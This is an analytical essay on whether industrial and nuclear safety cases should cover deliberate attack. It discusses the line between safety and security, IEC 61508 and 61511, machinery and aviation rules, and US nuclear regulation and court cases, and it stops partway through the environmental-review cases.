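# Deliberate attack and the scope of safety cases

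## Safety, security and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator usually reads it. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power as fields that require an explicit safety case. For decades, safety cases dealt with component failures, design errors and human mistakes. Deliberate harm was the responsibility of security, a separate profession with its own regulators, standards and culture. Paul (2015) wrote in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering "traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour".

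Whether a safety case can reasonably leave out attackers depends partly on what counts as safety. Engineers have drawn the line between safety and security in different places.

### The parts of a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues describe current practice as following a pattern that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the shutdown acts before the vessel can burst". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test records, failure statistics, calculations and reviews of program code. The argument, which Toulmin called the "warrant", explains why the evidence supports the claim. Assumptions are statements the argument takes for granted.

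Suppose a chemical reactor has an automatic shutdown to protect it against overpressure. The reaction gives off heat, so too much reactant raises the temperature, and with it the pressure, until the vessel may burst. An ordinary control system keeps the feed and the temperature within their working range. A separate system reads temperature sensors. When the reading passes a limit, this system closes the feed and opens vents that let the product expand into a larger space, which lowers the pressure. Ladkin describes a similar plant in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*.

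The top claim of the safety case might be that the reactor is acceptably safe for making a certain product at a certain site. A lower-level claim would be that the shutdown acts in time whenever the temperature passes the limit. Engineers could support that claim with test records for the sensors and valves, a calculation of how much the vents can carry, and a review of the shutdown program. The argument would also assume that the program now running is the one the reviewers read, and that the sensor signal reflects the real temperature in the vessel. Periodic checks protect both assumptions fairly well against wear and error, but much less well against a person with the skill and access to make the assumptions false and fool the checks too.

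### Hazard, risk and functional safety

A hazard is a potential source of harm, usually a system state that can lead to an accident. In the reactor, excess temperature is a hazard because it can lead to an accident in which the vessel bursts beside workers. Engineers concentrate on hazards because accidents also depend on things outside their control. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, illustrates this with air traffic control. A mid-air collision depends partly on whether the pilots are alert, which the control system cannot determine. But the system can keep aircraft apart, so the hazard is two aircraft coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

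Risk combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Ideally an engineer would calculate the expected loss by multiplying the loss in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Ladkin points out that the spread of outcomes is often too hard to establish, so engineers take the worst harm the hazard could cause and estimate how likely the hazard is and how likely it is to lead to that harm. If the resulting risk is too high, they redesign the system or add a safety function, which is meant to prevent the hazard or reduce its effects. British law requires the operator to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Menon and Vidalis note that this principle leaves some flexibility in how to do so.

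The reactor's shutdown is a safety function, and plant engineers call the separate system that carries it out a safety instrumented system. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems working correctly. A thick vessel wall also makes the plant safer, but it does so without detecting or responding to anything. The general international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

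### What an intruder can do to the reactor

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or to use it to cause harm. Attackers differ, so anyone who argues that a system withstands attack has to say which attackers they mean. A threat model is an explicit description of those attackers, including their aims, access, skill and resources. For the reactor, it might include a dismissed technician who still has a working password but exclude a foreign intelligence service.

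Every safety case needs some account of the system's environment, but Bloomfield and colleagues observe that it is often implicit. When a case has to consider attackers, they want it to state who the attackers are, what resources they have, and which outer protections, such as a guarded perimeter, it assumes someone else provides.

Ladkin distinguishes three effects that malicious intrusion can have on a plant's control systems, whether the intruder is a person or malware (malicious software).

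A deliberate attack can create a hazard. An intruder who opens the feed lets in more reactant, and the temperature climbs to a dangerous level. The analysts had already listed "temperature too high" as a hazard, with a stuck valve among its causes. Bloomfield and colleagues make the general point that considering attackers does not change the hazards, but may change the judgement of how likely they are to end in an accident.

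Intrusion can also make a hazard more frequent. Suppose a safety analysis assumes, based on experience, that the reactor overheats no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the shutdown may still work each time, but the vessel and its materials may wear out much sooner than the analysts allowed for, and their analysis no longer describes the plant. This problem is easy to miss because each day's overheating may not look like an accident.

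An attack can also disable the safety function. The intruder might block the signals from the temperature sensors, or alter the shutdown program so that it closes the feed but leaves the vents shut. This may have no effect until the reactor overheats for some other reason. Menon and Vidalis give two related examples from computing. In one, a breach removes the separation between safety-critical code and the rest, and in the other, a breach disables a backup system.

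A single intruder can combine these effects, overfeeding the reactor while holding the temperature reading steady.

### Where safety stops and security starts

Older definitions did not clearly account for this kind of sabotage. Rushby records that safety engineers defined a mishap as an "unplanned" event that results in death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment. Rushby's reason for the word "unplanned" concerns weapons rather than sabotage. Engineers often discuss the safety of weapons, which are meant to destroy things, and the word separates the loss of the launch vehicle from the loss of the target. Security specialists of the same period concentrated mostly on preventing unauthorised disclosure, and gave less attention to tampering or to attacks that deny people a service. Sabotage of a chemical plant was probably a marginal concern in both fields.

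The most common way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. *Security-informed safety* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, defines safety as relative freedom from threat or harm due to "random, unintentional acts or events", and security as freedom from threat or harm due to deliberate, unwanted, hostile or malicious acts. Other authors consider whether the consequences were intended. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, speak of security when the negative effects on someone's objectives are intentional. According to Karanikas (2018), Burns, McDermid and Dobson drew a similar line in 1992, calling an event security-related if its adverse consequences were intended and safety-related if they were not. The two approaches can classify ordinary cases differently when an act is deliberate but its harmful consequences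 are not.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish safety from security without having to judge anyone's intent. Broadly, safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. A leak from a reactor into a nearby town is a safety matter, and an intrusion into the reactor's control network is a security matter.

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses both distinctions together because the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary so much between contexts. As Karanikas summarises the framework, security risks are malicious and run from the environment to the system, while safety risks are accidental and arise from the system. An attack that makes the reactor poison the town fits neither description, because the cause is malicious but the harm comes from the system.

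### Four awkward cases

If a vandal smashes a railway signalling cabinet for fun and two trains collide, the NPSA definition makes this a security matter because the act was deliberate. The test that Karanikas attributes to Burns and colleagues makes the collision a safety matter because nobody intended it. The system-and-environment test gives both answers, since the vandal harmed the railway from outside and the railway then harmed its passengers. In practice, railways seem to classify such incidents by whether the act was deliberate. EIM, the association of European rail infrastructure managers, lists vandalism under rail security together with terrorist threats, suicides and metal theft, although cable thieves want the copper and don't care whether the signals fail.

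An owner who reprograms their car's engine for more power, and disables a protective limit in the process, is even harder to classify. The act is deliberate but neither hostile nor malicious, and whether it is "unwanted" depends on whether one asks the owner or the manufacturer. Blokland and Reniers suggest thinking of people's objectives as arrows, which conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart. The owner and the manufacturer disagree about the engine, but both want the driver to arrive alive, so it is hard to say whether their objectives are more than 90 degrees apart.

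Asking what comes from the environment does not help much either, because an analyst can count the driver as part of the system or as outside it. The wording of IEC 61508, a standard that does not itself cover cars, is also ambiguous. A passage that Ladkin quotes requires analysts to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action", and the tampering owner could come under either misuse or unauthorised action.

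Intent-based definitions are hard to apply to insiders because an insider's intent may be unknown. A technician authorized to be in the control room might change the temperature at which the reactor shuts down. Under all the intent-based definitions, this is a security matter if the technician wants to wreck the plant and a safety matter if the technician mistyped a number. The technician might also have raised the limit on purpose, against the rules, to stop nuisance shutdowns from interrupting production, without intending to create a danger. The altered setting looks the same in each case. Ladkin, drawing on a Chatham House report about nuclear power plants, lists insiders who introduce malware "deliberately or inadvertently" as a single vulnerability, which makes sense for a defender who has to stop both. The system-and-environment test works worst here because, if the staff are part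 of the system, the attack did not come from the environment.

Ladkin takes from the same report a 1992 incident in which a contractor was maintaining a nuclear plant's software remotely, using a computer that had malware on it. The malware entered the control system through a virtual private network, a protected connection whose careful construction, Ladkin remarks, helped the intrusion. Suppose that malware of this kind stops a plant. Somebody wrote it deliberately, perhaps without having heard of the plant, and somebody else loaded it by accident, so a definition based on acts gives different answers depending on which act one picks. A definition based on consequences would more likely make this a safety matter, since nobody meant to stop this plant, though the author may have meant to stop whatever machine the program reached. Seen from the plant's boundary, the intrusion is clearly a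 security matter. Whether it is also a safety matter depends on the effects of stopping, since a halted packaging line costs money but a halted cooling pump may overheat the reactor.

### Defining safety without regard to cause

Some authors avoid these puzzles by leaving the cause out of the definition. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, defines safety as freedom from accidents, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. She counts a chemical plant explosion under safety whether or not somebody intended it, because the harm is the same. She likewise treats a hostile actor who feeds false readings to an operator as another possible cause of a hazard that a failed sensor could also produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is close to this position in the 2022 edition of its glossary, which states that, in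 general, there is no exact distinction between safety and security. The glossary uses safety to cover harm from radiation "whatever the cause", and security to cover intentional actions that could cause or threaten harm.

Under these definitions, all four awkward cases are safety matters whenever they can lead to the relevant kind of harm. That seems the most natural reading of "safety" for anyone living next to the plant. It leaves open which specialists should do the work, and Leveson herself says that no definition is right or wrong, only more or less useful for solving the problem.

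Someone writing a safety case may find it more useful to sort the issues one by one than to settle the definitions of "safety" and "security". Bloomfield and colleagues take the claim "the system is safe and secure" and split it into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. At the reactor, theft of the product's recipe is only a security issue, unless the thief can use it to plan an attack. A vent that has corroded shut is only a safety issue. An altered shutdown program is both. A writer who excludes "security" from the safety case without first sorting the issues may leave out the altered program along with the stolen recipe.

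## How standards and laws leave attackers out, and how that has changed

Someone has to deal with the altered shutdown program once a safety case includes it. Few safety engineers know how to break into a plant network, and the site's security staff rarely know how fast the vessel heats up, so it makes sense to divide the work. Standards and laws have divided it in several ways, some of which leave nobody clearly responsible.

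### Exclusion, assumption and delegation

A scope exclusion states that a standard, an analysis or a safety case does not cover a certain class of causes or harms. The reactor's might read "this safety case does not consider deliberate interference with the shutdown". This is at least honest, because readers can see the gap. But the top claim, that the reactor is acceptably safe, then holds only if nobody interferes, and people who repeat the claim may well leave out that condition.

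An assumption that the environment is secure is harder to spot. The safety case might contain the premise "only authorised staff can reach the shutdown controller", and the rest of the argument may follow from it, but nobody has to show that the premise is true. It might be true when the plant opens and false five years later, after a contractor has installed a modem for remote maintenance.

Delegation means leaving a claim to another named party or process and relying on its evidence in the safety case. For example, the site's security manager might agree to show that only four named people can change the shutdown program. The manager would then give the safety engineers test results for the controller's access controls and a record of every change to the program.

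Many exclusions refer to a security standard, which can make them look like delegations. A real delegation has a named owner, a stated claim, and evidence that is reported back in the safety case. "See the security standards" names no owner, whereas "The IT department handles security" does, but the department could do everything it understands by "security", such as protecting the payroll, without ever examining the shutdown controller.

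Returning evidence to the safety case is probably the easiest part to neglect. Suppose a test finds that the whole night shift shares one password, and the report goes only to the head of IT. The safety case then rests on a claim that someone on the site knows is false. Evidence also has to keep coming after the plant opens, because a newly discovered weakness in the controller can undermine the claim even if the plant hasn't changed.

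A safety case that fails this test has omitted the attacker, whatever other documents it refers to. The plant may still be insecure if its safety case passes, because the named owner may be incompetent.

### IEC 61508 from 1998 to the third edition

Clause 1.2 j of the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), originally excluded "the precautions that may be necessary to prevent unauthorized persons damaging" functional safety or otherwise affecting it. The clause doesn't indicate who should take these precautions, even though they may be necessary.

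The 1998 edition deals mainly with electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but it also requires engineers to consider other kinds of protection, such as mechanical devices and external facilities. They work out the total risk reduction the plant needs and allocate a share to each kind of protection. A relief valve therefore has a stated role in the overall argument, even though the standard contains no detailed requirements for valves. The committee could have delegated protection against intruders in the same way, but the 1998 scheme leaves it out.

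The second edition, from 2010, brought attackers into the hazard analysis. Under clause 7.4.2.3, analysts "shall" determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that such action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, "a security threats analysis should be carried out". Clause 7.5.2.2 adds that once they identify threats, they "should" analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements.

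The change of verb matters because, in international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An assessor can reject a hazard analysis that ignores malevolent action, but analysts who write "an intruder could alter the shutdown program" and stop there have only failed to follow a recommendation.

The rest of the 2010 edition does little to make up for this. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Part 2, on hardware and systems, does not mention security. Part 3, on software, requires suppliers of certain software elements to describe in the safety manual any security measures they "may have" implemented against listed threats, so a supplier with no measures has nothing to describe. Clause 1.2 m also rules out requirements for security policies and for the services needed to carry them out. Ladkin concludes that the standard requires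 no specific action to improve cybersecurity, which seems right.

In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for voting, under the same title as the 1998 edition. Item l of clause 1.2 in the draft (IEC, 2025) requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the system's life. The next item repeats the 1998 exclusion almost word for word, but it mistakenly refers to "k) above" instead of item l. The error is trivial, but it suggests that the committee carried the old exclusion forward without much rewriting.

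Clause 1.1 of the draft confirms that, apart from the hazard and risk analysis, the standard sets no requirements of its own for malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity risk. But it adds that if a cybersecurity assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk, "it is essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases to ensure functional safety. Engineers could read this as an obligation, although "essential" is not the normal wording for a requirement and IEC's drafting rules do not allow requirements in a scope clause.

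The catalogue entry for IEC's final draft of Part 1 (2026) has a later scope statement that omits the sentence about essential measures. Under that statement, the standard "does not itself provide normative requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk", again apart from the hazard and risk analysis. A catalogue entry can be shorter than the clause it describes, so the sentence may still be in the draft itself. If the committee did remove it, the reason may have been the drafting rules and not a change of mind about attackers.

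The listed closing date for the final vote is 13 November 2026. The catalogue gives no result and still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. In a final vote, national committees normally approve or reject the text as it stands, so major changes to the wording are unlikely. Part 2 had no clauses on security in 2010, but the entry for IEC's final draft of Part 2 (2026) contains the same limit on malevolent action.

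For requirements and guidance beyond that boundary, the third edition refers readers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems, the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, and IEC TR 63069, a report on coordinating safety and security work. These references are useful, but they don't amount to a delegation under the test above, because the scope statement names no owner at the plant and doesn't call for security evidence to go back to the safety engineers. A good company will arrange both for itself.

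A note to clause 4.1 of the 2025 draft also allows a company to demonstrate conformity through a safety case with "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". The arguments must show that the system meets the requirements "in this document" when it operates in its intended environment. A safety case that follows the note could therefore list malevolent action among the causes of a hazard, describe the intended environment as secure, and include no evidence that anyone has secured it.

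### A firmer requirement for process plants

IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition states that "a security risk assessment shall be carried out" to find the vulnerabilities of the safety instrumented system. At the reactor, that system is the automatic shutdown.

The clause also requires the assessors to describe the devices covered, the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken against the threats. They must consider the design, installation, operation and maintenance of the system, and decide whether it needs further risk reduction. The threats include intentional attacks on hardware and software as well as unintended events that result from human error, such as a mistyped setting.

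Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design of the safety instrumented system to provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks". This makes IEC 61511 very different from IEC 61508 in practice, because the findings of the security assessment become an input to the safety design, and an assessor can ask the designers what they did about each one.

It is a little less clear who is responsible for the assessment. A note to clause 8.2.4 says that the company running the plant typically holds the necessary information, and that the obligation can then lie with this company instead of the supplier. That is sensible, since the supplier of a controller may not know which office computers can reach it. But the word "can" leaves the parties to decide between themselves. If neither the contract nor the safety case records who does the assessment, each company may think the other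 is doing it.

Ladkin considers these requirements insufficient too. The standard calls for access control on sensitive systems but gives no guidance on who should have access. Ladkin asks whether a plant's private security guards should have it. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but if one is typing, the other can't necessarily see what the typing does. Ladkin also argues that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 would eliminate the weaknesses that Chatham House found at nuclear plants, such as operators charging phones from USB ports in the control room and leaving factory passwords on equipment.

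This criticism seems too harsh if it means that an assessment under clause 8.2.4 would miss such things, because a competent assessor would look for factory passwords early on. But Ladkin is right that the standard guarantees only that someone makes an assessment and designs for its findings, and contains little about how good the assessment must be. Part 2 of IEC 61511 gives more concrete measures in a worked example, such as separate locked cabinets, virus checks, and no connection from the control or safety systems to the internet or to phone lines, but Part 2 is guidance, and a company may do otherwise. Ladkin finds more specific help in the device-by-device guidance published in 2017 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the regulator for industrial plants.

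The 2016 requirements remain current. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains Part 1 from 2016, with a 2017 amendment.

### Machines and the messages between them

The OPC UA Safety specification, for example, assumes a secure environment. OPC UA is a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial controllers, and its safety layer carries messages on which people's lives may depend. One controller might signal to another that a worker has opened a gate, so that a robot behind the gate stops.

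The safety layer does not rely on the network to deliver messages correctly. Each reply carries identifiers, a number the receiver uses to check that the reply is fresh, and a checksum calculated from the contents. If the checksum is wrong or a reply comes too late, the receiving controller falls back to safe values and the robot stops. These checks can catch messages that a faulty network has altered, delayed, repeated or sent to the wrong place.

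They are much weaker against a person who understands them. A checksum of this kind contains no secret, so an intruder who controls the channel can write "gate closed", calculate the matching checksum and send a message that passes. OPC UA can also sign and encrypt its messages, which would make this much harder, but that protection lies outside the safety layer, whose designers assume that the environment is secure.

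The OPC Foundation, the industry body behind OPC UA, has announced that OPC UA Safety is now certified to safety integrity level 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, as Innovation Post reports in *Interoperabilità dei dati, AutomationML entra nella OPC Foundation*. For a function in continuous use, level 3 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. This is a demanding target for faults, but it does not measure how often an intruder would succeed. A plant owner who relies on the certificate can turn the assumption into a delegation by making someone responsible for the network, stating which messages nobody else may alter, and having security test results sent to the people who write the safety case.

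Other machinery standards cover attackers in companion documents. IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021), on safety-related control systems for machines, excludes "specific measures for security aspects" and refers the reader to a report, IEC TR 63074. IEC has since issued this report as a technical specification, IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023), with clauses on assessing security risks and choosing a response to them. The specification concentrates on deliberate attacks that could stop a control system from keeping a machine safe.

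Even so, IEC TS 63074 does not cover physical manipulation, such as someone deliberately rewiring a safety-related control system or swapping its components, or a worker foreseeably bypassing a safety device by hand. For example, a press may have a switch that prevents it from closing while its guard is open. The specification covers an intruder who disables this protection over the network but not one who bridges the switch with a piece of wire, although the press can crush a hand in either case.

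The limit is reasonable because network attacks call for different skills and defences, and anyone who tampers with the machine by hand has already passed the fence and the gatehouse. But a safety case that cites IEC TS 63074 as its answer to sabotage covers only part of the problem, and its author has to find someone else to take responsibility for physical interference with the wiring.

Some documents bring safety and security work closer together. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (industrial automation and control systems), published in 2020, places hazard analysis and threat assessment side by side under risk assessment. It also has clauses on resolving conflicts between them and on managing changes to the plant. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard.

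### The EU Machinery Regulation

Companies can generally choose whether to follow an IEC standard, unless a law or contract requires it. But they must comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, on machinery, to sell machines in the European Union. It replaces a 2006 directive that required control systems to withstand operating stresses and "external influences" but did not mention malicious ones. The new regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give 14 January, the date in the text as first published, which was later corrected.

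The regulation addresses attackers in two of its essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires manufacturers to make control systems that can withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a bench drill with no data connection will presumably need much less protection than a robot that accepts commands from a remote office.

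Section 1.1.9 concerns corruption, meaning damage to software, data or signals. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". They must similarly protect hardware that carries signals or data relevant to connecting to or accessing the critical software.

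The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on sale, kept for five years after each upload. These records let someone check that the running program is the one the reviewers read. They help most if the people responsible for the safety case receive them. An intruder skilled enough to alter the program may also try to alter the log.

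"Third parties" in section 1.2.1 suggests outsiders, and a lawyer could argue about whether it includes the machine owner's own employees. But section 1.1.9 covers "accidental or intentional corruption" regardless of who causes it, so it applies to both a dismissed technician whose password still works and a careless one, and nobody has to establish a motive.

The regulation also allows something close to delegation. If a machine has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities presume that it meets the two requirements as far as the certificate covers them. The certification body examines a stated claim and produces evidence the manufacturer can rely on. However, a certificate for the machine's communication module does not establish that the whole machine stays safe under attack.

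### Aircraft certification

IEC 61508 does not cover commercial aircraft, which have their own rules. To get a large aeroplane approved by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), applicants must show under rule CS 25.1309 that failures with catastrophic effects are extremely improbable. They must consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes as well as equipment failures. But in its guidance, EASA defines "event" for this analysis and adds that the term "is not intended to cover sabotage".

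In 2020 EASA left that exclusion in place and added a separate rule, CS 25.1319. Applicants must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm its safety. To comply, they must show that they have identified and assessed the security risks and reduced them as necessary. They must also provide instructions for keeping the protections working in service, so that an airline does not undo them during ordinary maintenance.

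The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reached a similar position one aircraft model at a time. When a design has features that existing rules do not cover, the FAA can impose special conditions on it. In 2008 it required the Boeing 787, whose passenger network could connect to systems important to flight, to have protection against unauthorised access from the passenger side. In August 2024 the FAA proposed general rules for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers that would replace such special conditions and bring its requirements close to EASA's.

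This arrangement meets the delegation test better than those in the industrial standards. The applicant is responsible for the claim, which concerns the safety of the aeroplane rather than information security in general. Security specialists rate the severity of each effect on the same scale as the safety engineers, from minor to catastrophic. The authority that decides whether the aeroplane may fly sees both the security evidence and the safety assessment. An applicant can use separate teams and methods for safety and security without leaving a gap, provided the teams agree on which systems could bring the aeroplane down.

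The rule still leaves out some attacks. "Electronic interaction" includes malware and forged data, but the definition that applicants use excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Airport security and other design rules cover attacks such as carrying a bomb on board or cutting a cable. The definition includes a forged navigation signal but not a transmitter that drowns out the real signal, even though the crew may lose the same instrument in both cases.

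## The reasons given for excluding attack, and the objections

Scope clauses usually state an exclusion without arguing for it. US nuclear regulation is more informative, because in 1967 a Miami resident made the government defend its policy on enemy attack. The government's reasons, and others that engineers have given since, come down to five premises:

1. Defending against attackers is the state's job.
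2. Nobody can estimate how often attacks will happen.
3. The system is isolated, or too unusual to attack.
4. Security details have to stay secret, whereas reviewers have to be able to read a safety case.
5. Safety and security need different skills and work at different speeds.

A premise justifies leaving attackers out of a safety case only if it shows that considering them is unnecessary or pointless. Even a true premise may support only delegating that work.

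### Defence as the state's job

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two nuclear reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, feared "a bombing attack against them from Cuba" during the decades the reactors would run. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, told its hearing board not to consider the subject. It then made this policy a rule, 10 CFR 50.13, in 1967.

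The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, still had the rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), among its regulations in late 2025. It does not require applicants to provide design features or other measures "for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks and sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

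The AEC had a serious argument for excluding attack. A power company can't know which weapons a hostile state will have in thirty years, and no practicable reactor design could withstand all the weapons that already exist. The armed forces and security services, not power companies, are equipped to deal with such a state. The same enemy could also attack other vital industrial sites, so the AEC regarded the risk as one the whole nation shares. It added that the massive containment around a reactor, though designed for accidents, might well help in an attack.

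In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the AEC's policy of excluding enemy attack. The judges understood the AEC to have decided that requiring protection against foreign enemies would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They ruled only that Congress had left the AEC free to make that decision, and did not consider it their role to judge whether it was wise.

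One objection is that the armed forces deal with only some attackers. The judges thought that an applicant should have to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", even though the application could leave out an attack by the Cuban air force.

Many attackers fall between a massive military force and minor vandals. In November 1972 three hijackers made an airline pilot circle the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash into them. The plant suspended operations. Deinken's law review note *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* uses this incident to introduce a middle category of theft, sabotage and blackmail. The AEC's argument about bombers and missiles is much weaker for this category. But the rule refers to sabotage and to an enemy who may be any "other person", so a lawyer could try to stretch it to cover the hijackers.

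In practice, the government requires the owners of commercial nuclear plants to defend them against some attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes how the NRC sets security requirements against radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate acts that could endanger the public through radiation. The NRC decides which attackers a plant must be able to resist (the "design basis threat"), and the owner has to provide the protection. The state is therefore responsible for defending against attackers beyond that limit, and it supervises the owner's defence against the rest.

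This division of labour worked better when an enemy had to cross a guarded border. Air defences may stop a bomber, but the armed forces don't check the laptop that a maintenance contractor connects to a control network, which could carry malware from a foreign intelligence service. The NRC nevertheless repeated the exclusion in almost the same words for newer types of licence and design approval in *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007).

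A safety case can reasonably leave defence against hostile states to the government if it states where the government's responsibility begins. Otherwise the owner may assume that the security services are watching for an intruder whom they expect the owner to keep out.

### The missing frequency

To include attacks in a risk estimate, an analyst must estimate how likely they are. Records of past valve failures help to predict future ones, but they are a less reliable guide to attacks, which depend on an attacker's decisions. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, observe that likelihood is harder to estimate for threats than for accidents, and that this uncertainty has prevented researchers from finding a single meaningful measure. An invented frequency could make the analysis less trustworthy, so it may be more honest to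 calculate only the accident risk and state that attacks are excluded.

One example is the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the agency describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that examines both the probability of accidents and their consequences. The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. Its engineers used event trees to follow what could happen after an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, depending on which protective systems worked. They used fault trees to trace each system's failure back to failed pumps and valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes. Data on these smaller failures let them estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if no such system had ever failed.

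The engineers put the chance of a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The 1974 draft concluded that nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage, but that its consequences would be no greater than those of the worst accidents. Several commenters wanted more on sabotage, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and a study group of the American Physical Society. The group's own review, *Report to the American Physical Society by the study group*, examined sabotage as one way an accident could start.

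The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) responds by repeating that no comprehensive method existed for estimating the probability of sabotage against any target. It then describes nuclear plants as far less susceptible to sabotage than most other civil or industrial targets, and concludes that, with current security measures, the probability of successful sabotage appears to be low. This may have been a sensible judgement, since a thick containment and several separate cooling systems make a saboteur's job harder. But it was not based on a calculation, unlike the figure of one in 20,000.

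People can easily overlook the difference when they quote the results. The study's executive summary addresses how one can know that the study included all accidents. The answer lists earthquakes, floods and tornadoes among the causes that the engineers analysed, and judges it unlikely that they overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. The answer doesn't mention sabotage. If saboteurs caused one core melt in every 10,000 reactor-years, the total frequency of core melts would be three times the published figure. Nobody has shown that sabotage is anywhere near that frequent, but the published figure isn't evidence that it is rarer.

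The claim about consequences is stronger. A saboteur can't release more radioactivity than the plant contains, and the study had already considered very large accidental releases. But the NRC also expected the typical consequences of successful sabotage to be a small fraction of the maximum, and that is less well supported. The study's engineers combined releases, weather and exposed population in 140,000 ways, and the worst outcomes were rare partly because a large release had to coincide with unfavourable weather. A saboteur with some control over timing could wait for the wind to blow towards a city.

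Critics of the premise can also point out that experts once said the same about accidents. In 1957 the AEC published a study of major reactor accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts, who put the probability of the worst case in the range of one in a million per reactor per year. The same account says the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Eighteen years later the NRC published calculated probabilities for severe accidents.

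This comparison is limited because the engineers made progress by breaking a rare accident down into ordinary failures with records of their own, and a person's decision to attack doesn't break down like that. The better lesson from 1975 is that a very imprecise estimate can still be useful. The final version of the study used newer work that put the probability of a strong earthquake at a reactor site in the eastern United States 20 to 50 times higher than the draft had. The analysis still included earthquakes, and the finding that they added little to the chance of a core melt did not change.

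An engineer can also learn something about attacks without estimating their frequency. Johnson and Kelly suggest treating opportunity and access as indicators of likelihood. At the chemical reactor described earlier, a shutdown program that four named employees can change is safer than one that forty contractors can change from home, and an engineer can see this without knowing how many of the contractors are dishonest. The lack of a frequency therefore justifies leaving a number out of the safety case, but it doesn't justify ignoring the contractors' access.

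### Terrorism in environmental reviews

American courts have examined the same premise in disputes about environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them.

These reviews have to inform the agency's decision, but unlike safety cases, they don't have to show that the plant is acceptably safe. The agency may approve a project even after finding that it would do serious harm. So a ruling that lets an agency leave terrorism out of a review doesn't imply that a safety case can leave it out. The rulings are still useful because the NRC defended the omission with some of the five premises, and judges had to decide whether those premises were sound.

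The Act came into force after Siegel's case, and Deinken argued in the 1970s that it had narrowed the AEC's freedom to ignore sabotage. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a citizens' group challenged the licensing of the Limerick nuclear plant near Philadelphia. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, faulted the NRC for failing to consider design changes that could limit the harm from severe accidents, but it still allowed the NRC to leave out sabotage. The NRC had argued that it couldn't quantify the risk in any way that would help the decision, and the group had not shown that anyone could.

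The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reached the opposite result in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The case concerned a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. The NRC gave four reasons for not considering terrorism: an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, nobody could determine the risk, the Act did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public process was the wrong place for sensitive information.

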